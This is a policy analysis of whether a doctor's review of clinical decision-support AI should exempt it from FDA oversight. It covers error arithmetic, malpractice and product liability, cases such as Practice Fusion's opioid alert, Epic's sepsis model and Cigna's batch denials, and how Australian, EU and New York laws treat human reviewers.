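If the doctor could always tell whether she or the AI was right, only three errors would remain. If she always deferred to the AI, there would be ten. To make fewer than ten, she must keep her own answer in more of the seven cases where only she is right than of the 27 where only the AI is right. If she keeps it in five of the seven, she can keep it in at most four of the 27. This is hard when her own answer seems right to her in all 34.

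Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which found that groups combining humans and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone because humans and AI models made systematically different errors that canceled out. This is good evidence that human judgment still adds information. But the gain came from pooling several answers, whereas a doctor who reviews a recommendation makes the final choice herself, usually after seeing what the software proposes.

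Wu and colleagues found something similar when they had AI models review each other's advice. A model improved the result more when it reviewed another model's work than its own, which suggests that different models make partly different errors. A weak reviewer, whether human or AI, can make good advice worse. In this study, the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and a poorly arranged team could do worse than a single model.

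### The case against rewarding human review

This arithmetic is an objection to any rule that treats a reviewer's presence as a safeguard. In the invented example, the program that is wrong in 10% of cases leaves 7.85% of patients with wrong advice after a doctor's review, and it can be exempt. The program that is wrong in 1% of cases is a device if its maker lets it act without a doctor. The rule therefore applies lighter oversight to the arrangement with nearly eight times as many errors. The maker of the better program could also seek the exemption by adding a reviewer, but that would double the error rate.

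*Humanwashing* (2026) similarly argues that a typical definition of "human in the loop" is too vague to mean anything in practice, because it requires only that people have some input at some level. It cites Vaccaro and colleagues' findings against the widespread claim that adding a person automatically improves a system's performance. Wu and colleagues say that doctors can't keep checking every output as the volume grows. They expect health systems to move toward having clinicians audit the software instead.

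The objection is right that a reviewer's presence proves nothing about safety. But it depends on knowing which program is wrong in 1% of cases and which in 10%, and that requires testing. The objection therefore supports measuring errors with and without the reviewer, but gives little reason to remove the reviewer from an untested program.

Defenders of human review can also reply that average accuracy ignores how harmful each error is. An error rate counts a slightly low vitamin dose and a fatal overdose as one error each. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, one participant warned that putting AI-written patient histories straight into permanent records would cause "terrible mistakes" once the numbers were large enough. With the better program, the doctor corrects 3.5 errors and introduces 14.85, so her review reduces total harm if the errors she corrects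 are, on average, more than about four times as harmful as the ones she introduces.

A doctor is likely to recognize an absurd dose or a forbidden drug combination in AI advice. She is less likely to notice a missing test or referral, because nothing in the recommendation draws her attention to it. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI advice. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% if the doctor did nothing. These were difficult cases, and the percentages reflect experts' ratings, not injuries to patients. Even so, no system was close to safe enough for a doctor to stop considering what it might have left out.

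A doctor may also have information that the software lacks. The second trial by Goh's group gives the example of a two-centimeter nodule in a hospital patient's lung. The right plan may be an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, a scheduled one if the health system reliably follows up, or repeated scans if the patient has little time left. Experiments with written cases give the doctor and the AI the same facts, so they leave out this advantage and probably make human review look worse than it is.

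The advantage of pairing a clinician with AI depends on who reviews the output. A family doctor who has known the patient for years can add much more than a pharmacist who works through a queue of orders and sees only the record the software has already used. The doctor could also give the software facts missing from the record before it makes a recommendation, which might help more than correcting the recommendation afterwards.

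The remaining reply is that patients are entitled to have a person responsible for their care. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes human review as an ethical commitment and quotes a World Health Organization principle that "the final decision should remain with humans". A patient could reasonably accept a few more errors to have a doctor who listens to her objections and answers for the decision, and comparing error rates can't show that her preference is mistaken.

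But a patient's claim to a responsible person doesn't require a doctor to approve every output. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes letting a patient or clinician request professional review of the AI's output before anyone acts on it. Review on request would give patients someone to turn to without adding errors in cases that nobody questions, though a patient who doesn't suspect a mistake won't ask. The claim also doesn't justify less testing, since a patient can have both a responsible doctor and tested software.

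### Whether the combination is safe enough to skip FDA review

Most of these trials compared doctors who had AI with doctors who didn't, and the doctors with AI usually did better or about as well. None of the trials compared doctors using unreviewed software with the same doctors using software that the FDA had reviewed, so they don't show whether the software is safe enough to sell without FDA review.

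A program can greatly reduce a doctor's errors and still benefit from FDA review. Take the earlier hypothetical program that makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, which FDA review would have reduced to 20. Suppose the doctor would be wrong in 30% of cases without any software, or 300 times in 1,000. With the same invented rates for the doctor, the formula gives about 47 errors after she checks the unreviewed program's recommendations and about 28 after she checks the reviewed program's. The unreviewed program therefore cuts her errors from 300 to about 47, and FDA review would spare about 19 more patients.

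The best argument for the exemption also rests on these figures. If FDA review delayed the program by a year at a clinic that makes 1,000 such decisions annually, the doctors there would make about 253 more errors that year than they would have with the unreviewed program. The improved version would lead to 19 fewer errors a year than the unreviewed one, so it would take more than 13 years to make up for the delay.

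The argument holds only if the software makes doctors that much more accurate. In the Kenyan trial, the best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and there may have been no benefit. If that is typical, a year's delay does patients little harm. A tool that would prevent hundreds of errors should have a much larger effect in a trial.

It also assumes that the unreviewed program is wrong in only 5% of cases. If it were wrong in half of them, 333 errors per 1,000 would remain after the doctor's review, more than she would make alone. Inaccurate programs can reach patients. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in clinical use that did poorly when independent researchers tested it. Its score for telling patients who had sepsis from those who didn't was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

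Regulators can also permit a program to work without a reviewer if it performs well enough in testing. Sánchez describes an autonomous system that checks people with diabetes for damage to the retina. In a trial of 900 people, with no specialist checking its results at the point of care, it detected 87.2% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't, which met targets set in advance for the FDA. It missed about one affected person in eight, a rate doctors and patients know because its maker had to measure it.

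## Who is answerable when the reviewer misses an error

Defenders of the exemption say patients keep other protections when the device rules don't apply. States can discipline a careless doctor, and an injured patient can sue the doctor, the hospital or the software's maker. These remedies begin after someone is hurt, but the threat of discipline or a lawsuit could still prevent harm if it gave clinicians a reason to check the output and developers a reason to test the software. Somebody would also have to notice when a program keeps making the same mistake.

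### Claims against the clinician

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard, and that this injured the patient. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done, and each side usually calls expert witnesses to say what that is.

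Following software's recommendation is not in itself a defense. Suppose a program recommends ten times the usual dose of a drug and the doctor signs the order. The patient doesn't have to prove anything about the program, because a competent doctor would have recognized the dose as dangerous.

Suppose a program ranks an accepted cancer drug first because of a fault in its data. If a competent oncologist couldn't have seen the fault and might have chosen the same drug anyway, she probably met the standard of care, and the patient has no good claim against her. Malpractice law covers roughly the errors that a reviewer should have caught, so a patient harmed by an error the reviewer had no fair chance of catching would have to sue someone else.

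Other authorities place responsibility on clinicians too. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards issued guidance that makes doctors accountable for how they use AI, and the US health department finalized an anti-discrimination rule that covers decision support tools. Law360 reported a complaint from Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, that when an algorithm discriminates, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now". The rule also applies to hospitals and insurers, so "solely" is an overstatement, but the rule generally doesn't cover companies that only make the software.

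### Claims against the developer

A patient can accuse a developer of negligence, meaning it didn't take reasonable care in designing or testing its program. Product liability law can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody proves the company was careless. Courts developed that rule for physical goods, and many have hesitated to apply it to software. That may be changing. Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms in society, said courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do, according to Axios' *1 big thing* (2026).

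The maker of an exempt program lacks a defense against lawsuits that some device makers have. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that FDA premarket approval bars most state-law claims that a device should have been safer. Defenders of the exemption could fairly cite this difference, although the defense mainly protects Class III devices, and few decision support programs would be in that class.

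Even if a court treats software as a product, the developer can argue that the doctor is responsible. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed for prescription drugs and extended to medical devices, a maker meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor knows the patient and decides whether the benefit justifies the risk. The doctrine doesn't protect a maker that gave the doctor an inadequate warning.

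The learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug maker can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors, fits software awkwardly. Researchers count rashes in a drug trial, so the label can warn doctors that 2% of patients get one. A developer that has never measured how often its program fails in patients over eighty can't give doctors a comparable figure. A patient could argue that this made the warning inadequate, and the developer could answer that it told doctors to use their own judgment. Courts have decided too few cases about clinical software to show which argument usually wins.

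In a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Axios. Such licenses are agreements with the clinic or hospital, and patients rarely see them.

Criterion 4 gives developers another reason to write such terms, because it depends on what the developer intends. Documents that tell clinicians to review the advice can also help in court, as evidence that the decision was the clinician's. They are useful for both purposes even if clinicians seldom do so.

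A vendor with enough bargaining power can also make a hospital pay for claims about the vendor's own software through an indemnification clause, which obliges one side of a contract to cover the other's legal losses. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026) reports that the AMA is targeting these clauses.

### Whether blame makes clinicians check

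In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators took much of the blame, although a control-room light had misled them. The light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but they took it to mean that the valve was closed. Another case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes after the autopilot disconnected than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

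A doctor who uses exempt software also has formal authority but limited control. She signs the order, but the developer chose the data, the hospital bought the program, and an administrator may have decided how many patients she sees. She is better protected than Elish's operators in that her malpractice insurer normally pays the damages, but a claim can still cause her years of worry and damage her reputation.

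Defenders can reply that the threat of a lawsuit is useful. A doctor who would never have to answer for accepting bad advice might stop reading it, and she is the last person who can stop a wrong order. This argument is persuasive for an absurd dose or an obvious allergy. It is weaker for errors she lacks the information or time to find, because the threat doesn't give her more of either.

The threat of a malpractice claim is also weaker than it sounds. Localio and colleagues (1991) studied New York hospital stays from 1984 and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. The data are old, but a patient harmed by a subtle software error has even less reason to suspect that anyone was at fault.

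Liability may also push doctors to agree with software instead of checking it. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 people an account of a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50.0% of participants sided with the patient, and 72.9% did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

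A radiologist who knew these results would hesitate to reject anything the AI flagged, including its false alarms. But fewer people blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed once they learned that half of the AI's positive findings were wrong. A doctor can use that defense only if someone has measured the program's error rate. The participants read short accounts and did not deliberate as a jury would, so the percentages are only a rough guide to real verdicts.

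### Faults that repeat across patients

A lawsuit or a doctor's review concerns one patient, but a program's fault may be visible only in the results of thousands of patients.

Suppose 2% of patients over eighty have a serious complication when a program works properly, and a fault in its recommendations raises that to 4%. Each of 500 doctors treats 20 of these patients a year.

| | Program works properly | Program has the fault |
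|---|---|---|
| Expected complications among one doctor's 20 patients | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance that one doctor sees no complications | 67% | 44% |
| Expected complications among all 10,000 patients | 200 | 400 |

Nearly half of the doctors using the faulty program would see no complications all year, and most of the others would see just one. None of them could tell from their own results that anything was wrong. Anyone who pooled the results would find the extra 200 complications, if they knew what rate to expect.

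For regulated devices, accountability comes partly from the maker's duty to report injuries and malfunctions. Hospitals must also report deaths that a device may have caused.

Extending these duties to exempt software would help most with failures that someone can see, such as a missing allergy warning. It would help less with the fault in the example, because a doctor who doesn't suspect the program won't report it. Reports also don't show how many patients used the product without harm. The FDA warned in its 2020 report on excluded software that adverse event reports can't be used to estimate how often such events occur.

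Test cases can find faults that reports miss. The same FDA report describes a study in which hospitals entered simulated medication orders that would probably harm a patient, to see whether their decision support raised an alert or blocked them. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.5% in 2018, but was still only 46.1% on the more advanced checks. Clinicians at these hospitals could not have found the gaps by reviewing alerts, because the missed orders had produced none.

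### Practice Fusion's pain alert

In January 2020 Practice Fusion, which supplied electronic health records to medical practices, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations by the US Department of Justice. It admitted that it had sought and taken kickbacks from the opioid maker Purdue Pharma. Purdue paid nearly $1 million for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, and its marketing staff helped design the alert. Later that year Purdue pleaded guilty to charges that included its payments to Practice Fusion.

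The alert prompted doctors to record a patient's pain, then offered treatments ranging from a specialist referral to an opioid. It ran from 2016 to 2019 and appeared about 230 million times, according to Bloomberg. The Justice Department said that doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after receiving alerts that drug companies had helped design, but that doesn't show how many they would have written without the alerts.

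Formally, the alert did much of what the FDA asks of exempt software. It gave a clinician several non-urgent options for a common problem and let her choose. An opioid is a reasonable choice for some patients in severe pain, so a doctor could review the suggestion carefully, accept it and defend each prescription. The bias was in how often the opioid option came up and who had put it there. A reviewer can judge whether advice suits her patient, but she can't see why the program keeps giving it. The disclosures the FDA recommends under Criterion 4 don't include who paid for a recommendation.

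Defenders of the exemption can say that another law worked, since the kickback statute applies whether or not software is a device. FDA reviewers don't look for secret payments either, though they might have questioned the alert's medical basis. The Justice Department said Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts did not always reflect accepted standards. But the alert ran for about three years before the kickback law was enforced, and prosecutors had access to company records that no doctor using the alert could see.

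### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a leading American vendor of hospital records software, included a model that rated patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, which the FDA had not reviewed. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model scored 0.63, the figure Sánchez cited, whereas Epic had given its customers figures of 0.76 to 0.83.

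Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 843 of these stays and missed 1,709, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays in all, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. Clinicians did better on their own, and only 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic disputed the study, arguing that hospitals need to adjust the model to their own patients, and later revised the model. The study covered one health system, and its result depends partly on how researchers define the start of sepsis.

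A nurse who kept getting alerts for patients without sepsis could have worked out that the model raised many false alarms. She had no way to learn that it missed two-thirds of the cases, because a missed case produced no alert for her to review. At most she might have noticed that some of her sickest patients had never triggered one. Measuring the miss rate required tens of thousands of records, and researchers did it after hospitals had widely adopted the model.

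The case shows that hospitals can use a weak program for a long time when they rely on clinicians to judge it. It also counts in favor of the clinicians, who treated most of the flagged patients promptly on their own judgment. It doesn't show that the exemption failed, since the FDA now treats sepsis alerts as devices.

### What the FDA has on record

The FDA's public reports, which section 3060(b) of the Cures Act requires every two years, should give an overall picture of exempt software. The fifth report is due in December 2026.

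The second report, which the FDA published in November 2020, reached the same general conclusion as the fourth, that the benefits outweighed the risks. It cited a study in which an alert about unnecessary scans of the lower back reduced imaging by 9.6%. In another study, patients' ten-year risk of heart disease changed more favorably at clinics with decision support than at those without it. After an opioid tool was introduced, emergency visits fell but high-dose prescriptions did not change significantly.

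It also listed four adverse events involving decision support, one of them serious. In the serious one, a program did not warn of a patient's allergy, clinicians gave the drug, and the patient went into anaphylaxis and was flown to a larger hospital in critical condition. The other three were missed warnings about interacting or duplicate drugs, with no reported harm.

The 2020 and 2024 reports together list seven adverse events for decision support in four years of searching. In six of them, a warning failed to appear. Seven is not a credible total for software used across the country, and the FDA doesn't verify the reports it receives.

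According to the 2020 report, experts told the FDA that clinicians may rely too heavily on the software and that users often don't know the complex steps behind a recommendation. They also said that when the software recommends the wrong treatment, clinicians have difficulty finding where the error occurred. This is expert opinion, without a measurement of how common these problems are. But it contradicts the assumption behind Criterion 4, and the FDA has had it for six years.

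The agency asked for input again before the fifth report. The American Hospital Association replied in August 2026 that its members had seen decision support improve quality, safety and efficiency. It asked the FDA to make permanent its leniency toward programs that give a single recommendation, but supplied no figures on harms or benefits. Its members run the hospitals where any harm would occur, so they are better placed than the FDA to count it, though many may not be doing so.

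The association's own comments on another FDA request, about monitoring AI-enabled devices, suggest as much. It wrote that many AI systems are opaque, which makes their flaws harder for hospitals to find, and that some rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor AI at all, MedTech Dive reported. It wanted the FDA to require manufacturers to do the monitoring, but suggested excluding clinical decision support so that the agency could focus on higher-risk products. Excluding drug-interaction alerts is sensible, but excluding a program that ranks cancer treatments is harder to defend, because a legal exemption doesn't make the program's flaws any easier for a small hospital to find.

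### Who providers and developers think should answer

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Provider groups answered in October that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

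The same month, the AMA set out a broader framework that gives doctors, developers and health care organizations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In November it went further and called for federal and state laws to shield doctors from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. According to Axios, it also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance, and it would hold hospitals and insurers responsible for errors by products they require doctors to use.

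Developers have mostly argued about new FDA requirements, not about who should pay an injured patient. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, told the agency that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for monitoring and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances and suggested that models which don't change after release may not need it. The Consumer Technology Association conceded that few established protocols exist for deciding who should monitor generative AI once it is in use, but still asked the FDA to avoid burdensome mandates.

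AdvaMed has a point about devices, whose makers already have such duties. The FDA had authorized more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices by December 2025 (AdvaMed, 2026), so the duties have not kept such products off the market. The argument doesn't carry over to exempt software, which isn't subject to the rules that AdvaMed considers sufficient. The providers' proposal to the FDA wouldn't help there either, since it concerns devices.

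The AMA's insurance proposal could cover more programs, because a state or Congress could require insurance whether or not a program is a device. An insurer that had to pay for a program's errors would want to know the program's error rate before setting a premium. It would also see claims from many hospitals, though it would miss injuries that never lead to a claim.

The proposal to shield doctors from liability is more doubtful. If it protected them whenever they used the software as intended, a doctor could sign an absurd order without consequence, and patients would be less safe because she would have less reason to check it. A narrower version could protect her only from liability for errors that a competent reviewer couldn't have found, but malpractice law already does much of that.

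The AMA's main example is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may be unable to verify these inputs. If she can't, blaming her for the result is unfair, and exempting the software on the ground that she can verify them is equally hard to justify.

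## How other laws decide whether a human reviewer counts

Other laws on software that advises a person use three main kinds of test. A presence test depends on whether a human takes part in the decision. An influence test depends on how far the software determines the result, regardless of who signs it. A harm test depends on how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Each test gives companies a different way to reduce their obligations.

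### Australia's exemption

Australia has had an exemption much like the American one since February 2021. The medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), exempts software intended only to give or support a recommendation to a health professional. The software may not directly analyze a medical image or a signal from another device, and its maker may not intend it to replace clinical judgment. Before the exemption changed in November 2026, TGA's *Understanding clinical decision support system software regulation* interpreted the condition about judgment strictly. The software had to show the guideline, logic or evidence behind every recommendation, and the professional had to be able to verify it easily. A program that used a proprietary method to generate its advice did not meet the condition.

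Exempt software is still a device in Australia, unlike in the United States. The company that supplies it must notify the TGA within 30 working days, meet the general safety and performance principles for devices, and report adverse events. The TGA can take action such as a recall. The TGA therefore has a list of programs that claim the exemption and a way to learn of some of the harm they do, both of which the FDA lacks.

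Australia and the United States also differ on which programs are exempt. In one of the TGA's examples, a program that diagnoses diabetes from blood tests is not exempt, because it gives a diagnosis, even though an endocrinologist could check the figures in seconds. A program that lists treatments for a severe asthma attack in the emergency department is exempt because it follows a published handbook. The FDA would probably consider that decision too urgent for a doctor to review the output. The Australian position makes sense if the doctor knows the handbook and only needs a reminder, but not if she would have to look up the guideline while the patient struggles to breathe.

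The TGA wrote in an earlier version of the guidance that no AI-enabled program would meet the criteria. It later removed the references to AI but kept the rule that a program fails if clinicians can't see how it works, whether or not it uses machine learning. This test is better because a secret formula is as hard to check as a neural network.

The TGA's consultation *Proposed clarification of how Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) software is regulated* (2024) suggested going further by requiring exempt software to display its guidelines, calculations or logic in a way that let professionals verify the output "in a manner realistically performed in the intended clinical context". Of the 35 responses, 63% favored the changes to the exemption. Opponents said so much detail would clutter the screen, expose trade secrets and be too technical for clinicians to use. But if clinicians can't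 use the information, they can't review the software, so that last objection is a stronger argument against the exemption than against the proposal.

The TGA's broader review, *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described users who checked outputs less rigorously after a brief trial period, and developers who believed that software posed no meaningful risk when a human was in the loop. Some developers wanted health care providers to validate the outputs but limited their access to information about the data behind the product. These observations come from a consultation, and nobody measured how common the behavior was.

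Australia also lets makers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. In *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a TGA presentation from July, Harradine (2026) listed a systematic review of software notified as exempt among the agency's upcoming work. She reported that many software devices still broke the rules despite long transition periods. The amended exemption, meant to clarify when it applies, took effect on November 1, 2026, according to a notice beside TGA's *Updated classification rules for certain combination products*.

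### Denials signed in seconds

American health insurance shows what can happen when the law requires a doctor to make a decision but nobody checks how. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, reporters for ProPublica and Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx. It identified claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis and sent them to company doctors, who could sign denials in batches.

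Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told reporters that it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI, and that it didn't deny anyone care because it ran after patients had been treated. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead, but the allegations have not been proven.

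Cigna's best defense is that a doctor doesn't need to study each claim if the rule behind the denials is sound. A list of the diagnoses that justify a vitamin D test may well be more consistent than a tired doctor. But then the accuracy comes from the list and the doctor's signature adds nothing, so the law would protect patients better by requiring someone to test the list.

California has since made its requirement more specific. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's AI may not deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed professional competent in the clinical issue must make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could still rush its doctors, but it would have more trouble claiming that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a case had considered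 the patient's history.

### When a score counts as the decision

Under European data protection law, whether a human reviewer counts has come to depend less on their presence and more on their influence over the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents.

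European data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidance that a company can't avoid the restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve each result as a token gesture, even though a literal reading of the word would allow it. Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman refused a loan asked the agency to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights it gave to different facts. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

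In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that the result depends on that factual finding about how lenders behave.

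The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions. The bank would have that duty but generally wouldn't have the information, as Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains. A doctor using a proprietary treatment ranking is in a similar position. She answers for the decision, but the maker has the information needed to judge whether the ranking is sound.

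It is hard to tell from people's final decisions how strongly they draw on a score. Suppose staff at two banks each follow a score in 95 of 100 cases. At the first bank, they would have made the same decision without the score in 90 of those 95 cases, so it changed five decisions. At the second, they would have done so in only 60, so it changed 35, seven times as many. To measure this difference, someone has to find out what the staff would decide without the score.

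### Measuring influence in hiring

New York City tried to define in advance how much influence a tool must have on a decision to be regulated. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. The employer must obtain an independent audit of the tool for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

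An employer can easily stay below that threshold. Suppose it weights the software's score at 30%, and the applicant's years of experience and a manager's rating at 35% each. The law doesn't apply, but if nearly all the applicants have similar experience and ratings, the software's score still determines who gets the job.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. An employer without an audit might not use such software, or might have decided that its managers keep enough discretion for the law not to apply, which outsiders can't check.

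The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know whether software ranked them or how much weight the employer gave the ranking.

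California's privacy rules on automated decisions give businesses until January 1, 2027 to comply. They cover significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and health care, and give people the right to be notified, to get an explanation and, in many cases, to opt out. A business avoids these duties if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

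This is still a presence test, but a demanding one, because it specifies what the human has to do. It would exclude the kind of review ProPublica described at Cigna. An earlier draft would also have covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped that after businesses objected. So if a manager conscientiously studies a misleading score, the rules don't cover the software, however much the score influences her. The rules will also leave out much clinical software, because the privacy law exempts medical information covered by other health privacy laws.

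### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act considers both the harm an AI system could do and its influence on decisions. It lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, but Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) describes four ways to qualify for the exemption. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their health or job performance, always remains high-risk.

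Having a human reviewer isn't enough to keep an AI system out of the EU's high-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's purpose, which human oversight doesn't change, according to the law firm Freshfields. The person's role can still help to show that the system does only limited or preparatory work. The provider must document its own assessment before selling the system. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, noted that a company also can't split one influential system into several harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess them together.

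The condition about completed human activity resembles the advice that doctors should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But it may put too much weight on the human judging first. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered before they saw the AI's advice, and wrong advice still led some of them to abandon correct answers.

For systems that remain high-risk, Article 14 makes human oversight an additional duty, not a reason to relax the others. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations. Another provision requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face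 in a crowd to a database, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties fit the evidence better than simply requiring a reviewer, but the results of the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggest that awareness of automation bias doesn't eliminate it. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. There is no record yet of how it works in practice, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

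### Europe's device rule

The EU's medical device rules have no general exemption for software that a doctor can review. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a program that uses a patient's own data to check prescriptions for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. Much software of that kind is exempt in the United States.

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, classifies medical software by the harm it could cause. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. For Class IIa and above, an independent organization called a notified body must assess the maker's compliance before the software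 is sold.

Under guidance from European medical device authorities, a human reviewer can affect how software is classified. A table in the guidance classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software guides care. Software that only informs the treatment of a critical condition can be in Class IIa, while software that makes the diagnosis itself can be in Class III. Human judgment can therefore lower the level of scrutiny, but the software still needs an outside assessment.

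The rule has been expensive to apply. Almost any medical decision could cause serious harm if it went badly enough, so a literal reading puts modest programs in high risk classes. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation of the device rules as a whole found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The EU has also given many older programs until the end of 2028 to obtain the assessment, and until then patients get less protection than the text of Rule 11 suggests.

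In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of Rule 11 in its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*. The revision is meant to match software's class more closely to its clinical risk and to avoid high classes where the effect on patients is limited, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The change may be small, because almost all device software would remain in at least Class IIa, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. The current Rule 11 continues to apply unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the new version.

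The same proposal would take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk category, Medical Device Network reported. Device makers would avoid having to follow two overlapping sets of rules, but Article 14 would no longer apply directly to software that advises doctors unless the EU wrote a similar duty into the device rules.

### One program under six tests

The choice of test can change whether a human reviewer counts, as the American cancer program that ranks chemotherapy drugs shows. The last three rows of the table are hypothetical because they apply tests from lending, hiring and privacy law to a medical program.

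| Rule | Fact that decides | Result for the cancer program |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Whether the maker intends and enables review | Can be exempt |
| Australian exemption, before November 2026 | Whether the doctor can verify the advice, and whether the program tailors a treatment | Unclear, since a ranking for one patient may count as tailoring |
| EU Rule 11 | How much harm the decision could do | Device, with outside assessment |
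| SCHUFA test | How strongly oncologists draw on the ranking | Differs between hospitals |
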